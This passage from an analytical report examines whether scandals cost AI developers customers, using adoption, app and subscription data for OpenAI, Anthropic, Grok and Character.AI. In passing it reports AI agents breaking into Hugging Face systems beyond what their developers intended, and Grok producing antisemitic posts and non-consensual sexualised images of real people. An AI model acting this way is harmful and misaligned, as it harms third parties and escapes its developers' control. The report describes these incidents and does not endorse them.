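The share of businesses that paid for any AI rose from 55.2% to 56.8%, or by about 1,360 firms. Even if all of them had chosen OpenAI, the other 1,250 or so newcomers would have had to come from businesses that already used a rival. That is possible, because firms often add a second supplier and Ramp's totals don't show every firm that stops paying. OpenAI is much less likely to have replaced losses of 10% or 20% this way, but a few per cent of its customers could easily have left unnoticed.

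Large customers could also have quietly cut their use or negotiated better terms. Neither of Forlini's two reports on the hack names a business that did this, but that is weak evidence that none did. In the spring, the public learned of paused and reduced Claude contracts because Anthropic was trying to prove its losses in court. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a similar reason to publicise lost contracts after July.

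Advisers at the time assumed that customers would stay. CIO Dive reported that an analyst suggested businesses with a significant OpenAI partnership use it to press for more details about the incident. The analyst also recommended that businesses use AI models, including through OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, to look for weaknesses in their own security. The intrusion could therefore help OpenAI sell more products by showing companies what they had to defend against.

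Even Hugging Face, the main victim, was fairly generous. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, Axios reported. He was more critical two weeks later, telling Forlini that constant checking of agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring", but this criticised OpenAI's competence rather than its honesty. OpenAI's staff also stressed that the company had not intended what the models did, and many observers praised its candour. Research on trust repair would predict this mild reaction if customers saw the intrusions as accidents.

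Customers may also have felt that the incidents did not concern them. The leak of ChatGPT images is a small test of this explanation because it harmed OpenAI's own users. OpenAI's adoption rate stayed at 40.6% the month after the leak became public. But 53 images are very few for a service of that size, and they may have come from people who use ChatGPT privately, while Ramp records what businesses pay. A leak of many companies' confidential files would be a much better test.

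Customers who stay despite a strong reason to leave are more informative. Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that Anthropic's coding agent kept its dominant position even as a move to usage-based pricing sharply raised customers' costs. Many of those customers had switched to Claude Code from GitHub Copilot or Cursor only months earlier, so they were able to change tools. If higher bills did not make them leave, a break-in at another company was unlikely to.

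The episode cannot show whether high rankings protected OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had models at or near the top, and the July disclosures involved no low-ranked developer to compare them with.

### Costs that sales figures leave out

OpenAI's staff said at a security conference in August that the company had spent 3 million hours of processor time investigating the Hugging Face incident. They used AI agents to search more than 7 billion log entries. For *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) asked three specialists what this computing would cost. Their estimates ranged from $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip, with about $7 million the most likely figure.

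For OpenAI, this is a small sum. Revenue of $40 billion a year is about $4.6 million an hour, so even the highest estimate equals a little over three hours of sales. OpenAI may not have spent any extra money, because it could have used computing time already set aside for research. Its research would then have slowed instead, and an OpenAI engineer said at the conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

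OpenAI also halted some work on new models. It shut down and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved in the intrusion and barred its researchers from using it, Forlini reported. In August the company said it had paused parts of its AI development for two weeks, its first such pause over safety. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". An unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety policy, which required a pause, so the intrusion was only part of the reason.

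Anthropic temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In late September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It told Mills that it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had better safeguards and alignment.

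A developer that pauses could lose its place in the rankings, and with it whatever protection a high rank gives. OpenAI did not lose its place in the short run, as GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index in September. The later pause would affect models released after it. When both leading companies pause for similar periods, neither falls as far behind the other.

Regulators may cost the two companies more than lost customers do. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether both companies had broken consumer protection law. The commission had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding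 AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, about 170 times the most likely cost of OpenAI's log search. A fine is far from certain, because some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers tests like these, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

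## What happened to Grok after its scandals?

xAI's chatbot Grok gained paying businesses during its first major scandal, in July 2025, and app users during its second, in January 2026. xAI was not an established leader like OpenAI or Anthropic. Platformer's *Grok is on the rocks* (2025), by a journalist whose partner works at Anthropic, called Grok a "middling chatbot" and xAI's models "nearly state of the art". A developer can apparently get through a scandal without a secure place at the top of the rankings. But X, Elon Musk's social network, promoted Grok heavily, and some of the behaviour that caused the second scandal was something Grok's users had asked for.

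### Antisemitic posts, then a new model

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that over the first weekend of July, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them. On 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", repeated stereotypes about Jews and praised Hitler. xAI removed the instruction the same day.

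xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, so an earlier version wrote those posts, although Platformer said that Grok 4 began producing them "immediately upon release". The order matters because any business that signed up for Grok 4 did so after the posts had appeared.

Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, beating Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.8 points. But it did worse than its rivals at coding and creative writing, according to Platformer. xAI apologised for the posts, but EMARKETER's *Powerful but toxic* predicted that marketers might avoid Grok despite its technical lead.

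Businesses in general did not avoid Grok. The share of firms on Ramp paying xAI rose from 0.6% in June to 1.5% in July (Kharazian, 2025, *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*). xAI's share stayed flat in August, while Anthropic's rose by about one percentage point (Kharazian, 2025, *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch*).

A model launch normally produces a jump in users followed by a plateau, but new users could also have masked the loss of those who left over the posts. Without the scandal, xAI might have kept growing.

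Ramp also publishes figures for organisations that already have a generative AI supplier. Among the largest, the share using xAI rose from 5% in June to 7% in July and 8% in August. Among small and medium-sized ones, it rose from 4% to 6% and then 7%. Both shares then changed little until November. Large companies usually have more to lose from being linked to antisemitic posts, but they took up Grok about as quickly as smaller ones.

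The app also did well, ranking fifth among free apps in Apple's App Store in August, after xAI made its image and video tool, Imagine, free to everyone. The app's estimated share of the American market was many times higher in December than in January 2025, but those two estimates can't show whether growth slowed in July.

### The image scandal and two market shares

The second scandal began in late December 2025, when Grok started granting large numbers of requests to alter photos that other people had posted on X, such as requests to put women in transparent bikinis. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, describes an analysis by the nonprofit AI Forensics of 20,000 Grok images from the week to 1 January. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Governments on several continents condemned Grok or demanded action,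 and xAI answered a request for comment with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies".

Grok's share of the American market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Apptopia data in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Kantrowitz's *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) also used Apptopia's data but reported a rise from 12.0% to 15.2%.

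The two versions appear to divide the same number of Grok users by different totals. Reuters gives ChatGPT 52.9% and Gemini 29.4% in January, and with Grok these add up to all of the market:

52.9 + 29.4 + 17.8 = 100.1

Reuters' percentages therefore seem to cover only those three apps. Kantrowitz gives Grok's share of daily users across a wider group of chatbot apps that also includes Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek. His figure is about 86% of Reuters' in December (12.0 ÷ 14) and about 85% in January (15.2 ÷ 17.8), which fits if the three largest apps had about 85% of the wider market in both months. Both sources show Grok's share growing by about 27% from December to January. Kantrowitz's 15.2% is the better estimate of Grok's share of the chatbot market in January because it includes more competitors.

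Both figures may overstate how popular Grok was with the general public. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults in early March for the research organisation Epoch AI, and 5% had used Grok in the past week, compared with 31% for ChatGPT and 21% for Gemini. Grok makes up about 9% of those three figures combined, half the share Reuters reported. Sampling error could change the 5% by about a percentage point, too little to explain the gap. Some of the difference may arise because Apptopia counts daily users, and a small group that opens Grok every day raises its share of daily users more than its share of weekly users.

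### Publicity, promotion or the images themselves?

Grok's share of daily users grew by an average of about 0.9 percentage points a month between January and December 2025. At that pace it would have reached about 13% in January 2026, but it reached 15.2%. If growth would have continued at the same pace without the scandal, then the scandal, or something else that happened in the same weeks, added about two points to Grok's share.

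Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X puts Grok on its navigation bar and includes premium access in some paid subscriptions. This explains the rise throughout 2025 well, but it explains the January jump less well, because X had already integrated Grok when daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January.

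The downloads doubled just as news of the images broke, which suggests that the scandal attracted users by publicizing that Grok would make pictures other chatbots refused to make. Kantrowitz also reports that 82% of Grok's weekly users were male and that xAI had built features to attract them, including an anime companion that would take part in sexual fantasies. The male audience alone doesn't show why people came, since 77.8% of Claude's users were male too. The number of images people made is stronger evidence. An xAI executive said in February that Grok had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, compared with 1 billion that Google had recently reported for its own tool.

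A scandal can attract users even if most people find it repellent. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* found that the images provoked more visceral reactions than anything else in its survey, and that people of different political views reacted this way. But Grok's extra half a million downloads a day could have come from a small share of a worldwide audience. Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* fits this pattern. Awareness of Grok rose 7.5 points between two survey rounds, to 38%, but only 9% of people actively used it.

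Model rank probably had little to do with the jump. Neither Reuters nor Kantrowitz attributes it to a new model or a better benchmark score, and people who wanted a particular kind of image didn't need to consult a leaderboard.

Downloads of the Grok app fell by nearly 60% between January and April, from more than 20 million to about 8.3 million, according to AppMagic estimates reported by the Wall Street Journal and cited by Social Media Today. The April total averages about 277,000 a day, well below Apptopia's estimate for late December. The comparison is rough, because the estimates come from different firms and people install many apps over the holidays, but downloads may have fallen below their level before the January surge.

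Social Media Today attributes the fall in downloads to X restricting some of Grok's functions to paying users, which reduced interest. If so, Grok lost newcomers because its owner limited the misconduct, not because the misconduct offended them. The restrictions were incomplete. Reuters found in February that the chatbot still made such images when asked, although Grok's account on X no longer did. Some of the decline would also have happened as the news faded. Downloads count only new users, so the fall doesn't show how many existing users left.

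### Where the 0.174% figure comes from

In a Recon Analytics survey, 0.174% of respondents said they paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, and more than 6% said they paid for ChatGPT. Several articles cited the Grok figure that year, including Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026), which reports that the research firm surveyed 260,000 Americans. Georgia Wells, who reported the figure in the Wall Street Journal in May, describes the respondents as American consumers and workers who use AI (excerpted in Low, 2026). The quarter was only about half over when her article appeared.

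If all 260,000 people answered the question, 0.174% is about 450 of them. Wells reports that the percentage had remained flat. X had limited some image functions to paying users, so the flat percentage suggests that few of the people who came for the images were willing to pay for them. But some may have paid for an X subscription that included Grok without thinking of it as paying for Grok.

Ramp's figures imply that the share of its businesses paying xAI roughly doubled, from about 3.1% in June 2026, the last month of the survey's quarter, to 6.3% in October. Comparing the survey's 0.174% with Ramp's October figure would wrongly suggest that paid use grew 36-fold, because the survey counts individuals, while Ramp counts businesses that made a payment.

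### Which products does the 6.3% count?

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business later took the name SpaceXAI. In August SpaceX also bought the coding tool Cursor, so Cursor's customers could in principle have inflated SpaceXAI's adoption rate.

| Month, 2026 | Share of Ramp businesses paying xAI or SpaceXAI | Events |
|---|---|---|
| June | about 3.1% | |
| July | 4.0% | Grok 4.5, a model built with Cursor |
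| August | 3.5% | Grok Bot and Grok 4.6 launched; SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor |
| September | 4.1% | |
| October | 6.3% | Musk announced that Grok Bot would also use outside models |

The July figure comes from Ramp's August letter, the August and September figures from Ramp's data page, and the October figure from Kharazian. The apparent fall in August may reflect a revision, since Ramp also lowered its August figures for OpenAI and Anthropic after publishing them.

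The 6.3% covers subscriptions as well as tokens. Ramp does not list the products or merchant names that it assigns to SpaceXAI, but its other figures rule out the simplest kind of inflation. Ramp's *Rankings* show that 20% of its businesses buy AI coding tools, and Ramp's page on Cursor reports that 95% of the organisations that buy such tools use Cursor. If the two pages cover the same category, the share of businesses paying for Cursor is

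0.20 × 0.95 = 19%

Cursor's 19% is three times SpaceXAI's 6.3%. The businesses in the rankings seem to be heavier buyers of software than those in the October index, since 82% of them buy generative AI, compared with 56.8% in the index. Adjusting for that difference lowers Cursor's rate to about 13%, which is still more than twice SpaceXAI's. Ramp therefore cannot be counting all of Cursor's customers as SpaceXAI's. Ramp's table of token spending also listed the two separately in late October, ten weeks after the purchase.

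Ramp could still be counting some Cursor customers as SpaceXAI customers. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) offered a set of agents that work in a customer's apps and inboxes to subscribers of both Grok and Cursor. If SpaceXAI began to bill some Cursor customers in its own name, they would raise its rate without having chosen Grok. The timing does little to support this, since Cursor (2026) announced the completed purchase on 14 August and the large rise came in October. But billing could have changed later, and only Ramp's transaction records could show whether it did.

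The purchase probably helped in a more ordinary way, because Cursor already had business customers. The launch page for Grok Bot sends sales enquiries to Cursor's website. Wayt's *Why xAI Has an Uphill Battle Selling Grok to Businesses* reported that xAI's lack of experience with large companies was putting off potential customers, and that clients such as Morgan Stanley were mostly running small tests. Wayt's account gives a reason for Grok's weak business sales that is unrelated to either scandal.

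### Coding, price and politics

Kharazian attributes SpaceXAI's growth to its coding product and Grok Bot, and says the company also has an "immense compute advantage". He compares its path to that of Anthropic, which also grew through a coding agent. *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* similarly treated Grok 4.5 as a sign that SpaceXAI had begun to make products that businesses valued. The month Grok 4.5 launched was xAI's best on Ramp since July 2025.

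The October rise is harder to credit to Grok's capabilities. On 7 October, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Grok Bot would use other companies' models as well as Grok. A business could therefore become a SpaceXAI customer partly to use Anthropic's model, and a good product could attract customers however Grok itself ranked.

The newcomers probably spent little. SpaceXAI's adoption rate rose by more than half between September and October, from 4.1% to 6.3%, or about 1,900 firms. Among the firms whose tokens Ramp tracks, SpaceXAI's share of spending slipped from 2.5% in late September to 2.2% in late October. Total spending by those firms grew 8.9%, so the amount they spent on SpaceXAI's tokens hardly changed:

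1.089 × (2.2 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 0.96

Low token prices don't seem to have been the attraction either. SpaceXAI received 2.2% of spending for 1.5% of the tokens, so the tracked firms paid it nearly 1.5 times the average price per token. But these firms are more technical than Ramp's customers as a whole, and many newcomers may have bought fixed-price subscriptions, which could have been good value. Cursor also promised its customers more capable models at lower cost after the purchase.

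Politics may have protected Grok where rank did not. Slingshot Strategies found that people's opinions of Grok depended less on the product than on what they already thought of Musk. People who disliked Musk had probably never been customers, so Grok could not lose their business, while those who admired him had a reason to stay. Bloomberg's *xAI Sends Engineers to Client Sites to Win Business from OpenAI* (2026) reports that two months after the image scandal, Shift4, a payments company whose founder is an ally of Musk, said it would replace ChatGPT with Grok. Shift4 kept Claude for coding, so its loyalty did not extend to the task where Grok was weaker. xAI had also sent engineers to work at Shift4's offices, which may have mattered more than the founder's ties to Musk.

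Political loyalty could explain the October rise only if something about that loyalty changed that month. Kharazian found no evidence that businesses would leave SpaceXAI if the political climate turned against Musk. But Ramp's October figures end before the November elections, so they could not have shown such a reaction.

### Grok and the shield effect

If a high rank protects developers, xAI should have suffered more from its scandals than OpenAI and Anthropic did from theirs in July 2026. The business data show no clear loss for any of the three. In January 2026, at the height of the image scandal, xAI was ninth on Ramp's (2026) list of the software companies adding the most new customers, one place above OpenAI. This counts against the idea that developers need a top rank to keep their customers, but the evidence is weak because offensive posts and sexualised images are very different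 from break-ins by test agents. xAI also had few business customers to lose in its first scandal, because only 0.6% of businesses were paying it the month before.

Grok's history doesn't show whether a developer loses less from a scandal as its own rank rises. Grok gained customers or users during both scandals, so there are no measured losses to compare. The scandals also differed. The antisemitic posts were of no use to Grok's customers, while generating the images was a service that some users wanted, though it violated other people's privacy. A buyer of that service has no reason to punish the company for providing it, whatever the model's rank.

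The events best fit the prediction that customers return for a better model more than for an apology or a repair. Downloads fell after the image tool was restricted, and the large gains among businesses came with new products. In July 2025, however, xAI apologised, removed the faulty instruction and launched Grok 4 within days, so the effects of these three steps can't be separated. The gains of 2026 may also have come almost entirely from firms that had never paid xAI before. Ramp could check this by counting how many of the businesses that stopped paying xAI between January and March 2026 came back after Grok 4.5. If few did, SpaceXAI's new products mainly attracted new customers instead of winning back former ones.

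## When have members of the public switched assistants over conduct?

In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon hours after the government cut off Anthropic for refusing its terms. Large numbers of people then started using Anthropic's Claude, and many were still using it six months later. ChatGPT lost far fewer users than the headlines suggested, and its share of American app users had been falling about as fast before the deal.

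### What users say they want

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of AI assistants in late 2025, recruiting them mainly through Reddit and professional networks. They received 388 responses and based most comparisons on 237 of them. Claude averaged 3.80 on a five-point satisfaction scale, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek each averaged 3.78. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months.

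The survey asked people to rate nine reasons for choosing an assistant. ChatGPT's users rated its interface highest, while Claude's users gave their highest ratings to its fit with their work and the quality of its answers. None of the nine reasons concerned how the company treats other people, so the ratings don't measure how much that matters. Of 69 people paying for ChatGPT, 20.3% said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25%, or about $5 a month on a $20 plan.

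For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Yet among the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher.

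Claude was trusted less by non-users than by users. Among people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% of non-users and about 78% of users. Non-users were therefore still more likely to trust ChatGPT than Claude four months after the Pentagon dispute had made Anthropic famous. Zou notes that the survey does not show whether using Claude creates trust or whether people who already trust it are more likely to try it. The rankings may also mix trust in an assistant's integrity with trust in its competence.

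Polls of the wider public are mostly about AI in general. A Pew survey cited in Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Such worry gives people a reason to use AI less, but not to prefer one company over another.

Zou also ran a choice experiment. Each person made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price and in whether staff read users' conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The value of a feature comes from comparing its effect on people's choices with the effect of price:

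value of a feature = effect of the feature on choice ÷ effect of one dollar on choice

People were 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it promised that no human would read their conversations, and about one point less likely for each extra dollar it cost per month. Zou estimates more exactly that people valued this promise at $11.20 a month, compared with $6.46 for avoiding sponsored answers and $2.97 for keeping conversations out of training.

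People said they would pay these sums, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. All three features also protect the user, and the experiment did not vary how capable the model was or how its developer treated outsiders, so it does not show how much capability people would give up for safer conduct. Researchers could measure this by offering one plan that completes 85% of tasks, from a company whose agents have broken into another firm, and one that completes 80%, from a company with a clean record, and then varying the gap.

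Zou's results on privacy suggest that people's response to a developer's conduct depends on whether they know about it, as well as on how strongly they object. More than 80% of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their own assistant's developer trained on those conversations. Knowing was associated with using 0.34 more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, while an extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more.

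### What makes users angry

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to label posts as positive, neutral or negative about an assistant, then compared the periods before and after each new release. The strongest reactions mostly concerned what users themselves gained or lost:

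| Release | Change in positive posts | Change in negative posts | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 points | −10.5 points | a coding agent that had become widely available |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points | forced replacement of a familiar model |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 points | +16.0 points | failed access, censorship |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 points | +8.0 points | unmet expectations, Elon Musk |

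The anger over GPT-5 was partly about conduct, since OpenAI had taken away a model that some people relied on or felt attached to. Complaints fell after it released GPT-5.1, although Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe users as calmer more than enthusiastic. The Grok posts come closest to a judgement of a company, because many discussed Musk's politics as well as the model.

Reddit's users are more technical than most people, and an angry post does not mean its author left. The study also ends two months before the Pentagon deal.

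### The last weekend of February

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that OpenAI announced its own deal hours later. Calls to delete ChatGPT spread at once, and a Reddit post urging people to cancel received 30,000 upvotes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes Sam Altman admitting the following Monday that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

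The best-known statistic comes from Sensor Tower, the firm that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February. This compares one day's uninstalls with the previous day's. It does not mean that 295% of anything left, or even that a large share of users did:

uninstalls on Saturday = (1 + 2.95) × uninstalls on Friday ≈ 4 × uninstalls on Friday

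Lee does not say how many users delete the app on an ordinary day, so readers cannot turn the 295% increase into a number of people. About four in 1,000 users deleted it that Saturday if the ordinary figure is one in 1,000, but only about four in 10,000 did if it is one in 10,000.

A longer comparison is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged 200% more than in the previous 30 days, or three times the usual level. Over four days, that adds as many uninstalls as eight ordinary days would produce:

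4 × (3 − 1) = 8

If one in 1,000 users normally uninstalled the app each day, ChatGPT would have lost an extra 0.8% of its American app users in those four days. Some of them may have kept using its website or reinstalled the app later.

App reviews show how small the base behind a large percentage can be. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on Saturday, 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday, when they passed 5,000. Working backwards gives

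5,000 ÷ (5.8 × 2 × 8.75) ≈ 49

The 775% rise was therefore an increase from about 50 reviews to about 430, for an app with hundreds of millions of users.

The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. But Lee is comparing a weekend with a Friday, when more people are at work. Compared with the previous week, the number was down only 2%.

Claude's downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store on Saturday, up from 124th a month earlier, and on Monday it passed ChatGPT in American downloads for the first time. App Store rankings depend largely on new downloads, so an app with a small audience can rank first. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of it had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

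A campaign called QuitGPT tried to turn the anger into a lasting boycott. According to Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, its website said in June that 4 million people had joined. The count is the campaign's own, and joining does not prove that someone stopped using ChatGPT. Even if all of them had, they would have been about 0.4% of the roughly 900 million weekly users that ChatGPT had at the time of the deal, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

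The same article describes a much larger hypothetical boycott, in which 10 million people leave. If 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers and about $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. That is 0.6% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI had passed by late 2025.

### One, three and six months later

Apptopia publishes monthly figures for the share of daily users that each of the seven largest chatbot apps has in the United States:

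| Month, 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | nearly 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by about 3.3 points in March, the first full month after the deal. It had fallen by the same amount in February, when only one day came after the deal. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports a share of 57% the previous August, so the average loss before the deal was 2.5 points a month, and Gemini had gained the most from that decline. Any users ChatGPT lost to the backlash in March added little to a decline that was already under way.

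ChatGPT's net loss of users in March was too small to explain most of Claude's growth. For every 100 daily users the seven apps had in February, 42 were on ChatGPT and 4 on Claude. Apptopia's April brief reports that the market grew 5% in March, which brings the total to 105, with about 40.6 on ChatGPT and 10.5 on Claude. ChatGPT lost 1.4 users and Claude gained 6.5, so even if all 1.4 had moved to Claude, they would explain only about a fifth of its growth. These are net figures, though, and newcomers to ChatGPT could have replaced others who left in protest.

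How much the dispute contributed to Claude's own growth depends on how much Claude would have grown without it. Its share rose by about 2.5 points in February. The same rise in March would have brought it to 6.5%, in which case the backlash accounts for the other 3.5 points. But the February rise also multiplied Claude's share by about 2.7, and the same multiple in March would have brought it to 10.7% without any backlash.

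In its March brief, Apptopia said that Claude had been climbing since late January, and at first it credited better products and advertising more than support for Anthropic's stand. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* cites Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Daily downloads are better evidence for the backlash, because they jumped on the two days when the dispute peaked. The backlash probably sped up growth that would partly have happened anyway.

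Three months later, Claude's share of daily users had risen further. Apptopia's June brief put it at about 17% in May, while the number of people using ChatGPT each day had fallen 12% since January. Apptopia still concluded that Claude was "not stealing" mobile users from ChatGPT, because 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January. The share of ChatGPT's users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% to 3.7% over the same period. The two May overlap figures imply that Claude had one user for every 18 of ChatGPT's, far fewer than its share of daily users suggests, so they are probably rough.

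Adding a second assistant can still reduce use of the first. Apptopia's July brief found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the three other pairs of apps it studied, people spent more time in their old app after downloading a new one. But few people used several apps regularly. Between April and June, 86% of users opened only one chatbot app at least five times in a month. Awan and colleagues found far more people using several assistants because they surveyed enthusiasts and counted any use in six months.

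By August, six months after the deal, Claude was losing users. The number of people using it each day fell 7.0% that month, to 12.4% below its June peak, and downloads were 57% below their March high. Apptopia gives Claude's share as 14.4%, but that figure comes from a comparison that now included Meta AI, which lowers the share of every other app. The number of users is a better guide. It had risen 1,100% between January and May, to 12 times its January level, and had peaked in June, so in August it was still at least

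12 × (1 − 0.124) ≈ 10.5

times as high as in January. Most of what Claude gained in the spring had therefore lasted.

The summer decline is unlikely to be a response to the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Claude lost 7.0% of its daily users in August and 12.4% in total since June, so it had already lost nearly 6% in July. Most other chatbot apps were shrinking too.

Surveys show a smaller rise than the app data. In three surveys of American adults in March and April, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found that 3.0%, then 4.4%, then 4.3% had used Claude in the past week. The first survey took place after the deal, so it missed the initial jump, but the later ones give no sign that the new users quickly left.

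ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. It reached 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). The November figure is a third higher than at the time of the Pentagon deal. The growth in September and October also came after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### Did people stop paying?

Subscriptions are a stricter test of switching than downloads, because cancelling one means giving up a service. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribers, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also been paying for Claude.

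Of the 2,439 people who had been paying for both ChatGPT and Claude, 24.7% were paying only for Claude by the end of June and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. But this group made up less than 6% of the 43,296 ChatGPT subscribers in the sample. If they had stayed with ChatGPT as often as everyone else, it would have kept about 190 more subscribers, or 0.4% of the total.

YipitData warns that it may have missed some cancellations and that its figures do not show Claude caused people to leave. Some people may have cancelled in January or early February, before the deal. Comparing cancellations week by week would help, as would retention figures for the same six months a year earlier.

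Card payments show a similar pattern for Claude. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that Claude's number of paying consumers grew about 75% between January and June, based on the transactions of 28 million Americans. According to EMARKETER, the steepest rise came from late January through February. Anthropic's argument with the Pentagon was already in the news for part of that time, so those subscribers may have been rewarding Anthropic, but they may instead have been responding to its advertisements or buying its new coding tools. They cannot have been punishing OpenAI for its deal, because OpenAI had not yet signed it.

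### Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, looks like the opposite case. It was not a leader in the capability rankings, and it faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The shield effect would predict this outcome for a low-ranked developer with such a serious scandal.

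However, a company can go bankrupt after a scandal without its customers leaving. Legal fees and settlements can use up its money, or it may never have earned enough from its users to cover its costs. Only customers leaving or insisting on paying less would show that the public had punished it.

Character.AI still had a sizeable adult audience eight months before it failed. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found in February that 3% of American adults used it, including 7% of those under 30, compared with 6% of adults for Claude. The survey left out minors, the group most affected by the scandal. Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would bar minors from open-ended chats, so the company itself turned away many young users, whether or not they wanted to leave.

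In early December a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That is about 3% of its former valuation of more than $1 billion. Buyers in this kind of bankruptcy sale can usually leave most old debts and legal claims behind, so the cost of past lawsuits does not easily explain the low price. Bidders seem to have expected little profit from the service even without those claims. The scandal may have lowered their expectations by making new lawsuits and stricter rules more likely, and the sale also excluded the accounts of under-18s.

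OpenAI has also faced lawsuits over users' deaths, including one filed in August 2025 by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine. These lawsuits are a better comparison for the Character.AI case than the Pentagon deal is, because the alleged harm is similar and the companies rank far apart. But OpenAI also has tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so it could survive legal costs that would ruin a small company, even if neither lost any customers. Attributing the difference in how the companies fared to rank would require knowing how many users each lost after the lawsuits became public, with a separate count of those Character.AI had shut out.

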